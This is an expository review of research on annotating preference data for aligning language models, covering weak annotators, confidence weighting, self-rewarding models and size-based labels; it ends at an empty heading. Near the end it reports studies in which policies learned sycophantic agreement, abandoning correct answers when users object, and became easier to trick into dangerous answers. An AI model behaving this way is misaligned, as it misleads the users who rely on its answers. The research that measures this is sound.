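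Stopping training at the best moment recovered about five more points of the gap, but finding that moment requires correct labels. Training the student beforehand on the text of the responses, without preference labels, added 10 to 20 points. Together, the two methods brought recovery to 30–40%. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) similarly concludes from theory that the supervisor should be accurate and well calibrated, and that the student shouldn't train too long on the supervisor's labels.

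Burns and colleagues measured only the reward models' accuracy and didn't train a policy with them. Lee and colleagues had found that a reward model with lower test accuracy could produce the better policy, so the 10% figure doesn't show how much a weak annotator would harm a policy.

### A 125-million-parameter annotator

In *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, Tao and Li trained policies using about 100,000 pairs from Anthropic HH, which they divided into two parts. They used the first part to train OPT-125M, a small open model, to imitate the responses people had chosen, and then applied DPO with the human labels. They used the resulting model's implicit reward to label the second part.

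A larger policy was then fine-tuned on the responses that OPT-125M had chosen and trained with DPO on OPT-125M's labels. Another copy of the policy went through the same stages with the human labels for the same pairs. A gold reward model built on Mistral 7B scored the results.

An OPT-1.3B policy earned an average gold reward of 4.84 when trained on the small model's labels and 4.63 when trained on human labels, compared with about 2.23 before any fine-tuning. When Tao and Li repeated the experiment with five other random splits, the averages were 4.81 and 4.67. The reported variances, 0.12 and 0.14, imply that scores typically varied by about 0.35 between runs, so the small model's lead could easily be chance. The lead was larger for a Mistral 7B policy, 7.90 against 7.19. GPT-4 compared responses to 100 prompts for each of five policies and preferred the version trained on the small model's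 labels about as often as the version trained on human labels.

Tao and Li also varied the annotator while keeping OPT-1.3B as the policy. OPT-125M, OPT-1.3B and Llama 3 8B, all trained on the human labels, led to nearly equal gold rewards. GPT-4, which was prompted but not trained on those labels, led to a lower gold reward than OPT-125M.

### Agreement of 60.6%

OPT-125M's labels matched the human ones on only 60.6% of pairs, but the gold rewards show that the labels were more useful than this figure suggests:

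| Pairs and labels | Share of pairs | Gold reward, chosen | Gold reward, rejected | Quality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model agrees with people | 60.6% | 5.93 | 3.66 | 2.27 |
| Small model disagrees with people | 39.4% | 5.17 | 5.53 | −0.36 |
| All pairs, small model's labels | 100% | 5.63 | 4.39 | 1.23 |
| All pairs, human labels | 100% | 5.77 | 4.23 | 1.52 |

With the small model's labels, the average quality gap between preferred and rejected responses was 81% of the gap with human labels. Reversing 39.4% of the human labels at random would have reduced the gap to only 21% of its original size. The small model usually chose correctly when one response was much better, and its disagreements with people reduced the gap little because they involved responses of similar quality.

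In 44.3% of the disagreements between the small model and people, the small model's choice had the higher gold reward. Tao and Li conclude that a weak model can sometimes surpass human judgement, but the figure fits equally well with pairs too similar in quality to tell apart, since random choice would pick the higher-scoring response half the time. They also asked GPT-4 to judge each pair in a sample of the disputed ones ten times. Its more common verdict made up 66% of the answers on average, compared with about 62% expected from random answers. On pairs where the small model and people agreed, the more common verdict made up 84%.

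Some disagreements look like differences of taste. When a user asked which vegetables are healthiest, one response listed kale, broccoli, cauliflower and cabbage, while the other asked whether the user meant health benefits or nutrients. The human annotator preferred the question, but the small model and the gold reward model preferred the list.

A control experiment shows that the evaluation could detect bad labels. Tao and Li randomly reversed 39.4% of the human labels, so that agreement with people was again 60.6%. The resulting policy scored 3.91, while the one trained on the small model's labels scored 4.84. Removing the reversed pairs raised the score from 3.91 to 4.57, whereas removing the disputed pairs from the small model's data lowered the score only from 4.84 to 4.78.

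In Gao and colleagues' experiment, errors on close pairs did as much harm as random errors, perhaps because every error favoured a response that the evaluator had rated worse. Tao and Li measured the small model's disagreement with people, and their evaluator agreed with the small model in nearly half of those cases.

### How much came from imitation

Tao and Li also trained a policy only on the disputed pairs, so every label contradicted a person's choice. It still scored 4.01, which was 1.79 more than the model before fine-tuning. The policy had first learned to imitate the chosen responses. OPT-1.3B started out as a plain text predictor, and imitating either response in a disputed pair would probably have made it a better assistant, so the gain doesn't show that the labels were good.

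Imitation mattered in the full experiment too. Without it, the score fell from 4.84 to 3.83 with the small model's labels and from 4.63 to 3.77 with human labels. Tao and Li don't report a score for imitation alone, so the 1.79-point gain can't be split exactly between imitation and preference training. Most of it probably came from imitation, since the chosen responses in the disputed pairs were slightly worse on average than the rejected ones, and preference training could add little.

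The random control supports this reading. A policy trained only on the randomly selected pairs, with every label reversed, scored 1.53, which is 0.69 below the model before fine-tuning. In many of those pairs, one response was much better than the other, so the damage from reversing the labels outweighed any benefit from imitation.

### A trained small model against a prompted GPT-4

OPT-125M's win over GPT-4 reflects training data more than model size. The small model had learned the crowdworkers' particular habits from human labels in the same dataset, while GPT-4 had to use general instructions to infer what they wanted. GPT-4 might have done better with examples of their choices.

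The policy in the GPT-4 comparison was also small and dated. A stronger policy might benefit from distinctions that GPT-4 can make and a 125-million-parameter model can't. Tao and Li tested policies with up to 13 billion parameters, but for the larger ones they compared the small annotator only with human annotators.

Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) later made a more even comparison in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*. They trained small annotators on 30% of several preference datasets and had them label the rest. One dataset was UltraFeedback, whose original labels come from GPT-4, although the paper lists them under "Human". The comparison on UltraFeedback is therefore between GPT-4's labels and those of a small model trained on some of them.

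The table gives the share of test prompts on which a separate reward model scored the policy's response higher than the response from the model before preference training. OPT-125M labelled the pairs for OPT-13B, and Qwen2.5-0.5B labelled them for Qwen2.5-14B. IPO is a variant of DPO designed to reduce overfitting, and robust DPO is the corrected loss of Chowdhury and colleagues.

| Policy and method | GPT-4's labels | Small annotator, recipe of Tao and Li | Small annotator, weighted by confidence |
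|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-13B, DPO | 61.3 | 63.4 | 63.1 |
| OPT-13B, IPO | 63.4 | 61.3 | 66.4 |
| OPT-13B, robust DPO | 58.9 | 61.2 | 63.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, DPO | 78.1 | 78.3 | 80.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, IPO | 78.5 | 77.2 | 80.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, robust DPO | 72.4 | 75.1 | 76.8 |

Even without weighting, training on the small annotators' labels gave results within three points of those from GPT-4's labels, and higher in four of the six comparisons. After learning from roughly 18,000 GPT-4 labels, a small model could apparently produce the remaining 43,000 with no clear loss. However, each result comes from a single training run, and UltraFeedback's pairs may be fairly easy to label because they compare the best of four responses with one of the others.

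Training a small annotator on more data can improve it as much as making it larger. Afzali and colleagues found that increasing a Qwen2.5 annotator from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters raised its average agreement with human labels from 62.5% to 65.7%. Training OPT-125M on 30% of the available labels instead of 10% raised its average agreement from 60.4% to 64.8%.

A small annotator is much cheaper than GPT-4 if the developer already has human labels to train it on, or can reuse it for several datasets. Otherwise, the savings are smaller. In Tao and Li's experiment, labels from OPT-125M gave results close to those with human labels, even when OPT-125M had learned from only a sixteenth of the data, or about 6,250 pairs. Human labels for those pairs would cost about $4,200 at the $0.67 per label that Lee and colleagues estimated, compared with $6,000 for GPT-4 to label all 100,000 pairs at its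 2023 price.

### Weighting each pair by confidence

Tao and Li's recipe treats all labels alike, but an annotator's scores also indicate its confidence in each label. Afzali and colleagues use this information in confidence-weighted preference optimisation. They train the small model on human labels as a reward model, which scores each response. On the combined helpful and harmless data, the OPT-125M reward model agreed with people on 63.8% of pairs. When they used Tao and Li's recipe instead, agreement was only 52.1%, well below the 60.6% in the original experiment.

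The higher-scoring response becomes the chosen one, and the policy's loss on the pair is multiplied by

weight = 2 · ( σ( s⁺ − s⁻ ) − 0.5 )

where s⁺ and s⁻ are the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. The weight is 0 when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as the difference grows.

Suppose the annotator scores two answers about cleaning a car at 1.5 and 0.5. The difference is 1, σ(1) is 0.731, and the weight is 0.462. At the start of DPO training, when every pair has a loss of 0.693, this pair adds 0.320 to the weighted loss. A pair with scores of 0.6 and 0.5 has a weight of 0.050 and adds 0.035, so the policy learns about nine times as much from the first pair.

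The formula has a simple justification if the annotator is well calibrated, meaning, for example, that it is right 73% of the time when σ is 0.73. The chance that a label is wrong is then e = 1 − σ, and the weight equals 1 − 2e. Random errors shrink the average gradient by the same factor, so the formula weights each pair in proportion to its useful signal.

For example, suppose an annotator labels half of the pairs with 90% accuracy and the other half with 55% accuracy. If the pairs are otherwise similar, weighting them this way improves the signal-to-noise ratio about as much as collecting 60% more pairs. Discarding the less accurate half would do almost as well.

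Confidence appears to identify useful labels. When Afzali and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B on only the 30% of pairs with the highest confidence, its average result over three datasets was 70.0%, compared with 66.7% when trained on all pairs. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 66.9% and 60.8%. They selected these pairs using only the annotator's own scores, without a gold reward model.

The weighting can also amplify a confident mistake. One prompt in the Anthropic data was about getting away with not paying taxes. Neither reply was useful, but the small model preferred the one that told the user to download something from a browser over the one that named a website, with a weight of 0.9999.

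### Results with 30% of the human labels

In their main test of cost, Afzali and colleagues trained one policy on human labels for the whole dataset. They trained a second policy on the annotator's weighted labels for 70% of the pairs, after training the annotator on human labels for the other 30%. The measure is again the share of responses that score higher than those of the model before preference training.

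| Dataset | OPT-1.3B, all human labels | OPT-1.3B, weighted | Qwen2.5-7B, all human labels | Qwen2.5-7B, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless dialogue | 69.2 | 72.9 | 65.7 | 72.0 |
| Helpful dialogue | 70.2 | 72.7 | 58.5 | 70.8 |
| Both combined | 71.9 | 69.9 | 72.7 | 75.2 |
| Reddit summaries | 54.2 | 59.5 | 63.4 | 64.4 |

The weighted labels did better in seven of the eight comparisons, by 1.0 to 12.3 points, and worse in one. This is good evidence that a developer can do without most of the human labels, but weaker evidence that the small model's labels are better than human ones.

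These results call for caution, partly because those with human labels varied a great deal. For OPT-1.3B on the combined data, the policy trained on human labels scored 64.4% in the experiment on confident pairs and 71.5% in a comparison of different policies. This seven-point difference is larger than most of the gains from weighting. The policies also started from different models, each trained to imitate the responses that policy's annotator chose.

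Human labels may also have been a weak baseline. When an OPT-13B policy was trained with DPO on the combined dialogues using human labels, GPT-4 preferred its responses to the starting model's only 43.9% of the time, so by this measure the training made the model worse. With weighted labels, GPT-4 preferred the policy's responses 51.9% of the time.

The method also failed when the policy generated new responses during training. Qwen2.5-3B scored 55.1% on the combined dialogues when the small annotator labelled each new pair, compared with 73.3% when the annotator had labelled a fixed set of responses in advance. An existing reward model, also with half a billion parameters, produced a score of 85.3% in the same setting, so a small annotator can work. Afzali and colleagues attribute the failure to the annotator's training data, because the annotator had learned to compare responses that differed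 from the policy's new ones.

A small annotator also depends on a balanced set of human labels. When four fifths of its training pairs concerned harmlessness and one fifth helpfulness, the policy scored 3.1 points lower on helpfulness than with an even mixture. With the proportions reversed, the policy scored 4.4 points lower on harmlessness.

### Models that label their own responses

Some developers have the model annotate its own responses. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had Llama 2 70B write responses, score them and train on the results. They first fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to judge a response. The model itself had written the judgements in those examples, and the team kept only the ones that ranked responses in the same order as people had.

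In each round, the model wrote four responses to each new prompt and scored every response three times on a scale from 0 to 5. The team averaged the three scores to reduce random variation. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses formed a preference pair, unless their scores were equal. The team then trained the model on these pairs with DPO, and the resulting model wrote and judged the next set of responses.

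| Stage | Agreement with human rankings | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Average answer length | MT-Bench: maths, code and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After imitation training | 78.7% | 9.9% | 1,092 | 3.83 |
| After one round of DPO | 80.4% | 15.4% | 1,552 | 4.05 |
| After two rounds of DPO | 81.7% | 20.4% | 2,552 | 4.17 |

The win rate rose by about five points in each round. But these win rates are not corrected for length, and the model's answers became 42% longer in the first round and 64% longer in the second. Some of the gain may reflect GPT-4's bias towards long answers. The later models also did better in a human evaluation, but it covered only 50 prompts and the researchers were the judges.

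The model became a better judge mainly because of the human rankings. Before training on the 1,630 ranked examples, it agreed with people on 65.1% of pairs. Those examples raised agreement by 13.6 points, while the two rounds of training on its own labels added 3.0. The method also relied on other models. A chat version of Llama 2 wrote the new prompts, and Claude 2 compared successive versions of the model being trained to help the team decide when to stop each round.

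### Where self-labelling stops helping

Yuan and colleagues expected the gains to level off eventually, but two rounds of DPO were too few to show when. Harder tasks already showed little or no gain. Scores on the maths, coding and reasoning part of MT-Bench rose by only 0.34 on a 10-point scale, and accuracy on school maths problems fell from 60.3% to 57.7%.

A simpler form of self-reward shows why improvement can run out. In *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), the reward for a response is the log-probability that the current model gives it, with no written judgement. When this reward is put into the penalised objective behind DPO, the best new policy satisfies

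π_new(y|x) ∝ π_old(y|x)^(1 + 1/β)

With β = 1, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to one. If a model gives the right answer 60% of the time and a particular wrong answer 40% of the time, the right answer's probability rises to 69%, then 84%, then 96%, and later rounds can add little. If the wrong answer starts at 60%, the same training raises its probability instead.

A written judgement can correct some of these errors, because a model may be able to pick out a better response that it seldom produces. This advantage should shrink as the model's responses improve, because the best and worst of four good answers are harder to tell apart than those of four uneven ones, so more pairs end in ties or unreliable labels. Since the same model writes and judges the responses, it can also favour those with its own weaknesses in every round.

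Later methods change how the model scores itself. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) replaces the written judgement with the implicit reward the model acquires through DPO. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) trains a model so that its different ways of scoring a response agree. Agreement may remove some random errors, but it can't reveal a mistake that all the scores share.

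*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that earlier self-labelling methods perform poorly on mathematics. Its method has the model judge each step of a solution instead of the whole answer. The model then has less to check at a time, but if it misunderstands a step when solving the problem, it may make the same mistake when marking it.

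## How much of the gain comes from the responses and not the labels

When preference training improves a policy, much of the gain can come from the responses in the pairs, regardless of who labels them. In one experiment, policies trained to imitate GPT-4's answers did at least as well as policies trained on its labels. In another, researchers used no judge and always marked the response from the larger of two small models as better. Training on these pairs worked as well as training on a dataset that had cost about $10,000 to label. Later researchers had less success with this method on other policies, and found that it can also train a policy to copy the larger model's undesirable behavior.

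### Imitating GPT-4 or learning from its labels

A developer can use a strong model to write answers for the policy to imitate, or to label pairs of answers for DPO. Sharma and colleagues compared the two using about 46,000 single-turn prompts from ShareGPT. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Claude wrote the answers as the teacher, and GPT-4 or Claude labelled the pairs as the critic.

To test feedback, they first trained a base model to imitate the teacher's answers to 10% of the prompts. For each of the other prompts, they paired the teacher's answer with one from this model, had the critic mark the better of the two, and trained the model on these preferences with DPO. For comparison, they trained other models only by imitation, using all the prompts. Using so few prompts for the first stage did little harm, since Llama 7B learned almost as much from imitating 10% of the answers as from imitating all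 of them.

With GPT-3.5 as the teacher and a stronger model as the critic, feedback could raise the AlpacaEval win rate by more than ten points over imitation alone for most of the base models. Llama 7B gained much less from GPT-4's feedback. The researchers then trained the same base models to imitate the critic's own answers, with no preference training. These models matched or beat the ones trained with feedback in every case. When GPT-4 was both teacher and critic, DPO added little or nothing to imitation.

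Sharma and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's labels mostly made up for GPT-3.5's weaker answers. They got a similar result with reinforcement learning, starting from a Mistral model that had imitated GPT-3.5. Reinforcement learning on GPT-4's preferences added at most 3.4 points and DPO added 14.4, while imitating GPT-4's answers gave roughly 20. They suspect a limited computing budget held back the reinforcement learning.

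Imitation could also cost less than labeling, because a judge has to read both answers to compare them. At GPT-4's 2023 prices, writing a 300-token answer to a 100-token prompt would cost about $0.02. Lee and colleagues estimated a cost of $0.06 for labeling a pair of summaries in both orders.

However, the evaluation may have favoured imitation, because the critic was also the evaluator. Li and colleagues found that evaluators favour models that imitated them far more than models that learned only from their labels. Imitation also doesn't always produce the larger gain. Zephyr improved with DPO but not with a second round of imitation, though the answers it imitated came from models of very different strength.

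The base models in the study are now old, and both critics were strong, so it doesn't measure how much performance would drop with a weaker critic. It does suggest that a weak annotator does less harm when the policy has already learned from excellent answers. The finding may not apply to human feedback, because people often find it easier to recognise a good answer than to write one.

### Perfect labels on weak responses

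Sharma and colleagues used a small simulation to show how feedback can fall short even when the labels are as good as possible. In this simulation, a type of problem known as a bandit, a policy chooses among 100 actions with fixed rewards. The teacher's choices centred on the 80th percentile of reward and the untrained student's on the 40th. For imitation, the student learned from 500,000 of the teacher's actions. For feedback, the researchers drew 500,000 pairs from the student's own actions, labelled them using the true reward, fitted a reward model and calculated the best policy:

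π_new(a) ∝ π_student(a) · exp( r(a) / β )

Here r(a) is the learned reward for action a, and β was 0.1. Feedback improved the student, but imitation led to a higher average reward, even though it produced more varied actions.

Under the formula with β = 0.1, an action whose reward is higher by 1 becomes about 22,000 times more likely relative to the other action. But if the student originally produced it once for every billion times it produced the other, the new ratio is still only about 1 to 45,000. Such an action would also almost never appear among the 500,000 pairs, so the reward model would have almost no data for estimating its value. A smaller β would favour high-reward actions more strongly, but it would also magnify the effect of the reward model's errors.

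This explanation fits the standard recipe, in which the policy writes both responses, better than it fits the study's main experiment. In that experiment, the teacher wrote one response in every pair, so good responses weren't missing. With GPT-4 as the teacher, DPO still added little.

### Swapping data between Llama and Mistral

The researchers also checked whether Llama 7B had gained so little because its own answers made poor training pairs. They trained Llama 7B on the pairs containing Mistral 7B's answers, and Mistral 7B on the pairs containing Llama 7B's. The table gives AlpacaEval win rates:

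| Policy | Pairs with Llama 7B's answers | Pairs with Mistral 7B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5% | 71.1% |

Using Mistral's answers raised both win rates by 2.6 points, which could be chance, since each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points. Changing the policy made a difference of 23.5 points. If the pairs followed the study's usual design, GPT-3.5 wrote the other answer in each pair, so the swap changed only half of the responses. The result is still a reason not to compare annotators across studies that trained different base models, because the policy can matter far more than the preference data.

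### Learning from the difference between two responses

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) proposed in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a policy can learn from the difference in quality between two responses, which they call the delta, even when neither response is better than what the policy already writes. Training the policy to prefer the better response could therefore help it even when training it to imitate that response wouldn't.

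The first test used a countable feature, the number of bold headings in a response. Before training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 per response.

| Training | Average number of headings afterwards |
|---|---|
| Imitate responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| Imitate responses with 2 headings | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, both responses with 3 headings | 6.1 |

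Imitation made the model's output more like the examples, so it wrote fewer headings. DPO trained it to favour more headings, and it ended up turning nearly every word into one. The two controls rule out a general effect of DPO, since reversing the labels had the opposite effect and pairs with no difference had almost no effect. The experiment shows that a small difference in style can dominate a policy's output if it is present throughout the dataset.

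The effect on general quality was much smaller. Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 50,000 prompts. This raised its average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.3. Reversing the preferences lowered the average to 63.2 instead, and training the model to imitate its own answers lowered it to 62.7. In a separate test, they removed the stronger models' responses from UltraFeedback. DPO on the remaining pairs raised the same model's average to 64.5, while imitating the chosen responses lowered it to 56.1.

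### A 3B model in place of a GPT-4o judge

Geng and colleagues then tried to replace the preference data of Tulu 3. The Tulu team had generated responses to about 271,000 prompts with strong models such as Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. GPT-4o scored the responses, and for each prompt the highest-scoring one became the chosen response and a lower-scoring one the rejected response. Geng and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o's annotation cost about $10,000, or nearly four cents per prompt.

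The researchers' replacement dataset used the same prompts, and they trained the same starting model, which had eight billion parameters and no prior preference training. Qwen 2.5 3B generated every chosen response and Qwen 2.5 1.5B every rejected one. No judge evaluated the pairs, and generating the responses took about 6% of the original computation. The researchers made two more datasets in the same way from other small models.

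| Preference data | Average of 11 benchmarks | GSM8K | MATH | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 57.2 | 76.0 | 31.2 | 71.3 | 12.2 |
| Tulu 3, judged by GPT-4o | 63.0 | 84.2 | 42.6 | 80.4 | 32.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 83.4 | 42.6 | 78.6 | 36.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 | 81.5 | 40.9 | 75.0 | 24.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 79.8 | 39.9 | 72.5 | 15.8 |

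The best of the three cheap datasets matched Tulu 3's, and its lead of 0.4 points is too small to show that it was better. The method also worked on a different policy, OLMo 2 7B, which rose from 50.0 to 55.0 with the Qwen pairs and to 54.8 with its original judged data.

The small model Qwen 2.5 3B averaged 57.5, about the same as the starting policy, but scored 63.1 on MATH, twice the policy's score. Some of the improvement in mathematics may therefore have come from learning the methods of a model that was better at mathematics. That can't explain all the gains, because Qwen 2.5 1.5B scored only 66.2 on GSM8K, and training on its answers still raised the policy's score from 76.0 to 79.8.

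### GPT-4o's labels on the same responses

Replacing Tulu 3's dataset changed the responses as well as the labels. To separate the two effects, Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel the pairs of responses from Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B, then trained the policy again. GPT-4o preferred the larger model's response in 80.5% of pairs. The policy trained on GPT-4o's labels averaged 62.9, compared with 63.4 for the one trained on labels based on model size.

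GPT-4o's labels raised the policy's TruthfulQA score from 57.7 to 62.4 but lowered its MATH score from 42.6 to 40.6. Its AlpacaEval 2 score also fell, probably because its answers grew about 200 characters longer and the benchmark corrects for length. Using a frontier judge on these responses changed what the policy learned but brought no overall benefit.

If GPT-4o's labels were all correct, 19.5% of the size-based labels would be wrong. If those mistakes were also random, training would need about 2.7 times as many pairs to make up for them. Performance did not fall overall, which suggests that many of the disputed pairs were close in quality, or that 265,000 pairs were more than enough. The five judges in *Tulu 3* may have led to such similar policies partly because most competent judges will pick the same response when the models that wrote them differ greatly in strength.

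### How large the difference must be

Geng and colleagues made 21 datasets, one from each pair of seven Qwen 2.5 models ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They measured the quality gap in each dataset by having GPT-4o score 10,000 responses from each model on a scale from 1 to 5. A larger gap led to a better policy until the gap reached about 0.55 points, after which widening it made little difference. Tulu 3's data followed the same curve.

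The quality of the chosen responses mattered less. Once they were about as good as the policy's own, better ones brought little benefit. Tulu 3's chosen responses scored 4.44 on the five-point scale and Qwen 2.5 3B's scored 3.98, yet the resulting policies performed equally well. The chosen responses still have to meet some minimum quality, since those from the 1.5B model led to smaller gains than the size of the gap would predict.

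Training on two datasets made the policy worse. In both, the chosen responses came from the 72B model, and the rejected ones came from the 32B or 14B model. The policy became less likely to produce either response. The DPO loss allows this because it depends only on the difference between the two responses' log ratios. In the earlier car-cleaning example, log ratios of −5 and −18 would give the same loss as +5 and −8. Geng and colleagues suggest that this is particularly harmful when both responses are much better than the policy's own, because the policy learns to avoid good answers.

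DPO on the 3B model's answers also improved the policy more than imitating the 72B model's answers did, which seems to contradict Sharma and colleagues. The starting policies probably account for much of the difference. The Tulu policy had already imitated answers written by people and GPT-4o, so it had little to gain from more imitation. The policies in the earlier study had imitated only GPT-3.5, and they improved a great deal when trained on GPT-4's answers.

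### Why two weak teachers can help a stronger student

Geng and colleagues also prove that this kind of learning can work in logistic regression, a simple method for sorting inputs into two classes. In their setting, each model is a direction in a high-dimensional space, and its accuracy depends only on its angle to the correct direction. At 90°, the model does no better than guessing, and each 18° reduction in the angle adds ten points of accuracy.

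Suppose the student is 80% accurate and two teachers are 70% and 60% accurate. Their angles are 36°, 54° and 72°, and the cosines of those angles are 0.809, 0.588 and 0.309. Training makes the student more likely to give the stronger teacher's label and less likely to give the weaker teacher's. When the teachers agree, the two effects cancel, so the student learns only from their disagreements. On average, training moves it in the direction

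(stronger teacher's direction) − (weaker teacher's direction)

The component of this difference along the correct direction is 0.588 − 0.309 = 0.279. This is positive, so the difference points the right way even though both teachers are worse than the student.

The difference also contains the teachers' errors, which can make the student's own errors worse. The student improves at first if

(c₁ − c₂)(1 − c₀²) − c₀ · overlap > 0

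where c₀, c₁ and c₂ are the cosines for the student, the stronger teacher and the weaker teacher, and the overlap measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors lines up with the student's errors. With these numbers the first term is 0.096, so the overlap must stay below about 0.12. Random directions in a large space are almost always nearly perpendicular, which keeps the overlap small. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such pairs of teachers would help the student. Training for too long can still do harm, as the student gradually takes on the teachers' errors.

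The 90% figure depends on the assumption that the teachers' errors point in random directions. But two real language models may differ in the same irrelevant way on almost every prompt. For example, one may consistently use more bold text than the other.

### When style reveals the generator

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, show how much such a difference can reveal. Suppose a feature of style appears in a share p₁ of the larger model's responses and a share p₂ of the smaller model's. A classifier that sees only this feature can identify the chosen response with accuracy

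½ + ½ |p₁ − p₂|

For example, if the larger model uses bold text in 90% of its responses and the smaller one in 30%, bold text alone identifies the chosen response 80% of the time. A policy could fit most of the labels by learning to prefer bold text, without learning anything about quality. This shortcut can exist even when both models use bold text equally often overall. If one uses more of it for mathematics and the other uses more for code, bold text still predicts the chosen response within each subject.

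When many models write the responses, each model's responses can be chosen in some pairs and rejected in others, which weakens the link between a model's style and the label. The link won't disappear if better models also tend to write in a certain way, such as at greater length.

Curci and colleagues tested preference data whose responses came from a single pair of models. They started with a dataset designed for OLMo 2 1B, with responses from many models and labels from a judge. They kept its prompts but replaced the responses with those of a larger and a smaller model from the same family, always marking the larger model's as better. Training on the original data raised OLMo 2 1B's average on four benchmarks by 4.8 points. Training on the new datasets, which used several different pairs, lowered it by 0.1 points on average. They also trained six other models on responses from Qwen3-4B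 and Qwen3-0.6B. Three got worse, and the other three stayed the same or improved much less than with the original data.

During training, the policies nevertheless told chosen responses from rejected ones about 27% more accurately on the single-pair data than on the original data. This suggests that they were learning a shortcut. Length was an obvious one, as Qwen3-4B's response was longer than Qwen3-0.6B's in 82% of pairs. The OLMo 2 pairs had no such difference in length, but formatting could still separate chosen responses from rejected ones. On maths answers, a classifier using only features such as bold text and hash signs scored a random chosen response above a random rejected one 83% of the time (its AUROC) for one OLMo 2 pair, and 100% of the time for another pair of models.

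A similar shortcut may have affected the reward model that Sharma and colleagues used for reinforcement learning. It predicted GPT-4's preferences on 84.2% of held-out pairs. In every pair, GPT-3.5 had written one answer and a fine-tuned Mistral model had written the other, so some of that accuracy could have come from recognising GPT-3.5's style.

Curci and colleagues' main comparison changed both the responses and the labelling method, so it doesn't show that the missing judge caused the shortfall. They therefore tried mixing responses from nine models, still without a judge. They sorted the models into three tiers by benchmark score and labelled the response from the higher tier as better. Compared with single pairs, this raised the average gain from 0.8 to 2.0 points for Gemma 2 2B and from 0.6 to 1.5 for Qwen2 1.5B. Qwen1.5 4B gained slightly more, and Mistral 7B slightly less. All four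 models still did much worse than with the judged data, so the variety of responses explains only part of the shortfall.

The two studies may disagree because they used different policies and different pairs of generators. In Geng and colleagues' best dataset, the chosen responses were slightly shorter on average than the rejected ones (709 tokens versus 777), partly because the smallest models sometimes repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. Favoring longer answers was therefore a less useful shortcut than in the Qwen3 data. A developer who wants to use model size as the label should try several pairs of generators and check whether length or formatting predicts the label.

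### How Olmo 3 combines the two methods

The makers of Olmo 3, a more recent family of open models, use model size for about half of their preference data and a strong judge for most of the rest. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, describe the mixture for the seven-billion-parameter model:

| Number of pairs | Responses | How the better response is chosen |
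|---|---|---|
| 125,000 | Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B | Always Qwen3-32B's |
| 125,000 | A pool of 23 open models of varying ability | GPT-4.1 judges them |
| 10,000 | Conversations with several turns | Separate synthetic methods |

In *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers report that they first tried to improve their older judged dataset by using better models to write the responses, but this brought no benefit. The judged pairs became much more useful once the team also made sure that the rejected responses were clearly worse. Judged pairs and size-labelled pairs improved different benchmarks, and training on both gave the best overall result.

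Using a judge to label the pairs didn't prevent length bias. Before filtering, the chosen response was more than 538 tokens longer than the rejected one in a fifth of the judged pairs, and more than 564 tokens longer in a fifth of the size-labelled pairs. The best number of pairs also varied from task to task, so a developer can't assume that adding cheap pairs will keep helping.

### Learning the larger model's faults

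A larger model can be better overall and still behave worse in specific ways. Blank and colleagues measured one such behavior, sycophantic agreement, in which a model gives a correct answer and then abandons it when the user objects. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions and 11 objections, from a mild "Are you sure?" to a demand that the model correct itself immediately.

Olmo 3 7B gave in 12% of the time before DPO and 32% after DPO on the full mixture. Training on only the size-labelled pairs raised the rate to 35%, while training on only the judged pairs produced less than half of the full mixture's increase. When the researchers reversed the size-based labels, so that Qwen3-0.6B's responses became the chosen ones, the rate fell to 0.6%. Qwen3-32B gives in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, and the policy apparently learned this difference along with the difference in quality.

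Inspecting the pairs wouldn't have revealed the problem. Only 4% of the data was multi-turn conversations, and none of those showed a model abandoning a correct answer under pressure. A judge found that about 6% of both the chosen and the rejected responses agreed with a view the user had expressed. Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most linked to sycophancy didn't reduce it. GPT-4.1 more likely lowered the rate because the judged responses came from many models, so no single model supplied all the chosen ones. It probably didn't do so by spotting sycophancy, since the text looked neutral.

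The same thing happened with Tulu 3. Its original judged data slightly reduced sycophantic agreement, but the rate of agreement more than doubled when Blank and colleagues replaced the responses with ones from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B. They tested only policies with seven or eight billion parameters, on factual questions.

Safety can suffer in a similar way. Qwen 2.5 3B is easier to trick into answering dangerous requests than Qwen 2.5 1.5B, averaging 57.6 on three tests of resistance against the smaller model's 71.1. Training the Tulu policy to prefer the 3B model's responses over the 1.5B model's lowered its average on those tests from 90.1 to 74.7, compared with 79.1 for the data judged by GPT-4o. Geng and colleagues suspect that the prompts caused some of the fall in both cases, and that the difference between the two Qwen models added to the fall with the Qwen data.

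### Where a judge is still needed

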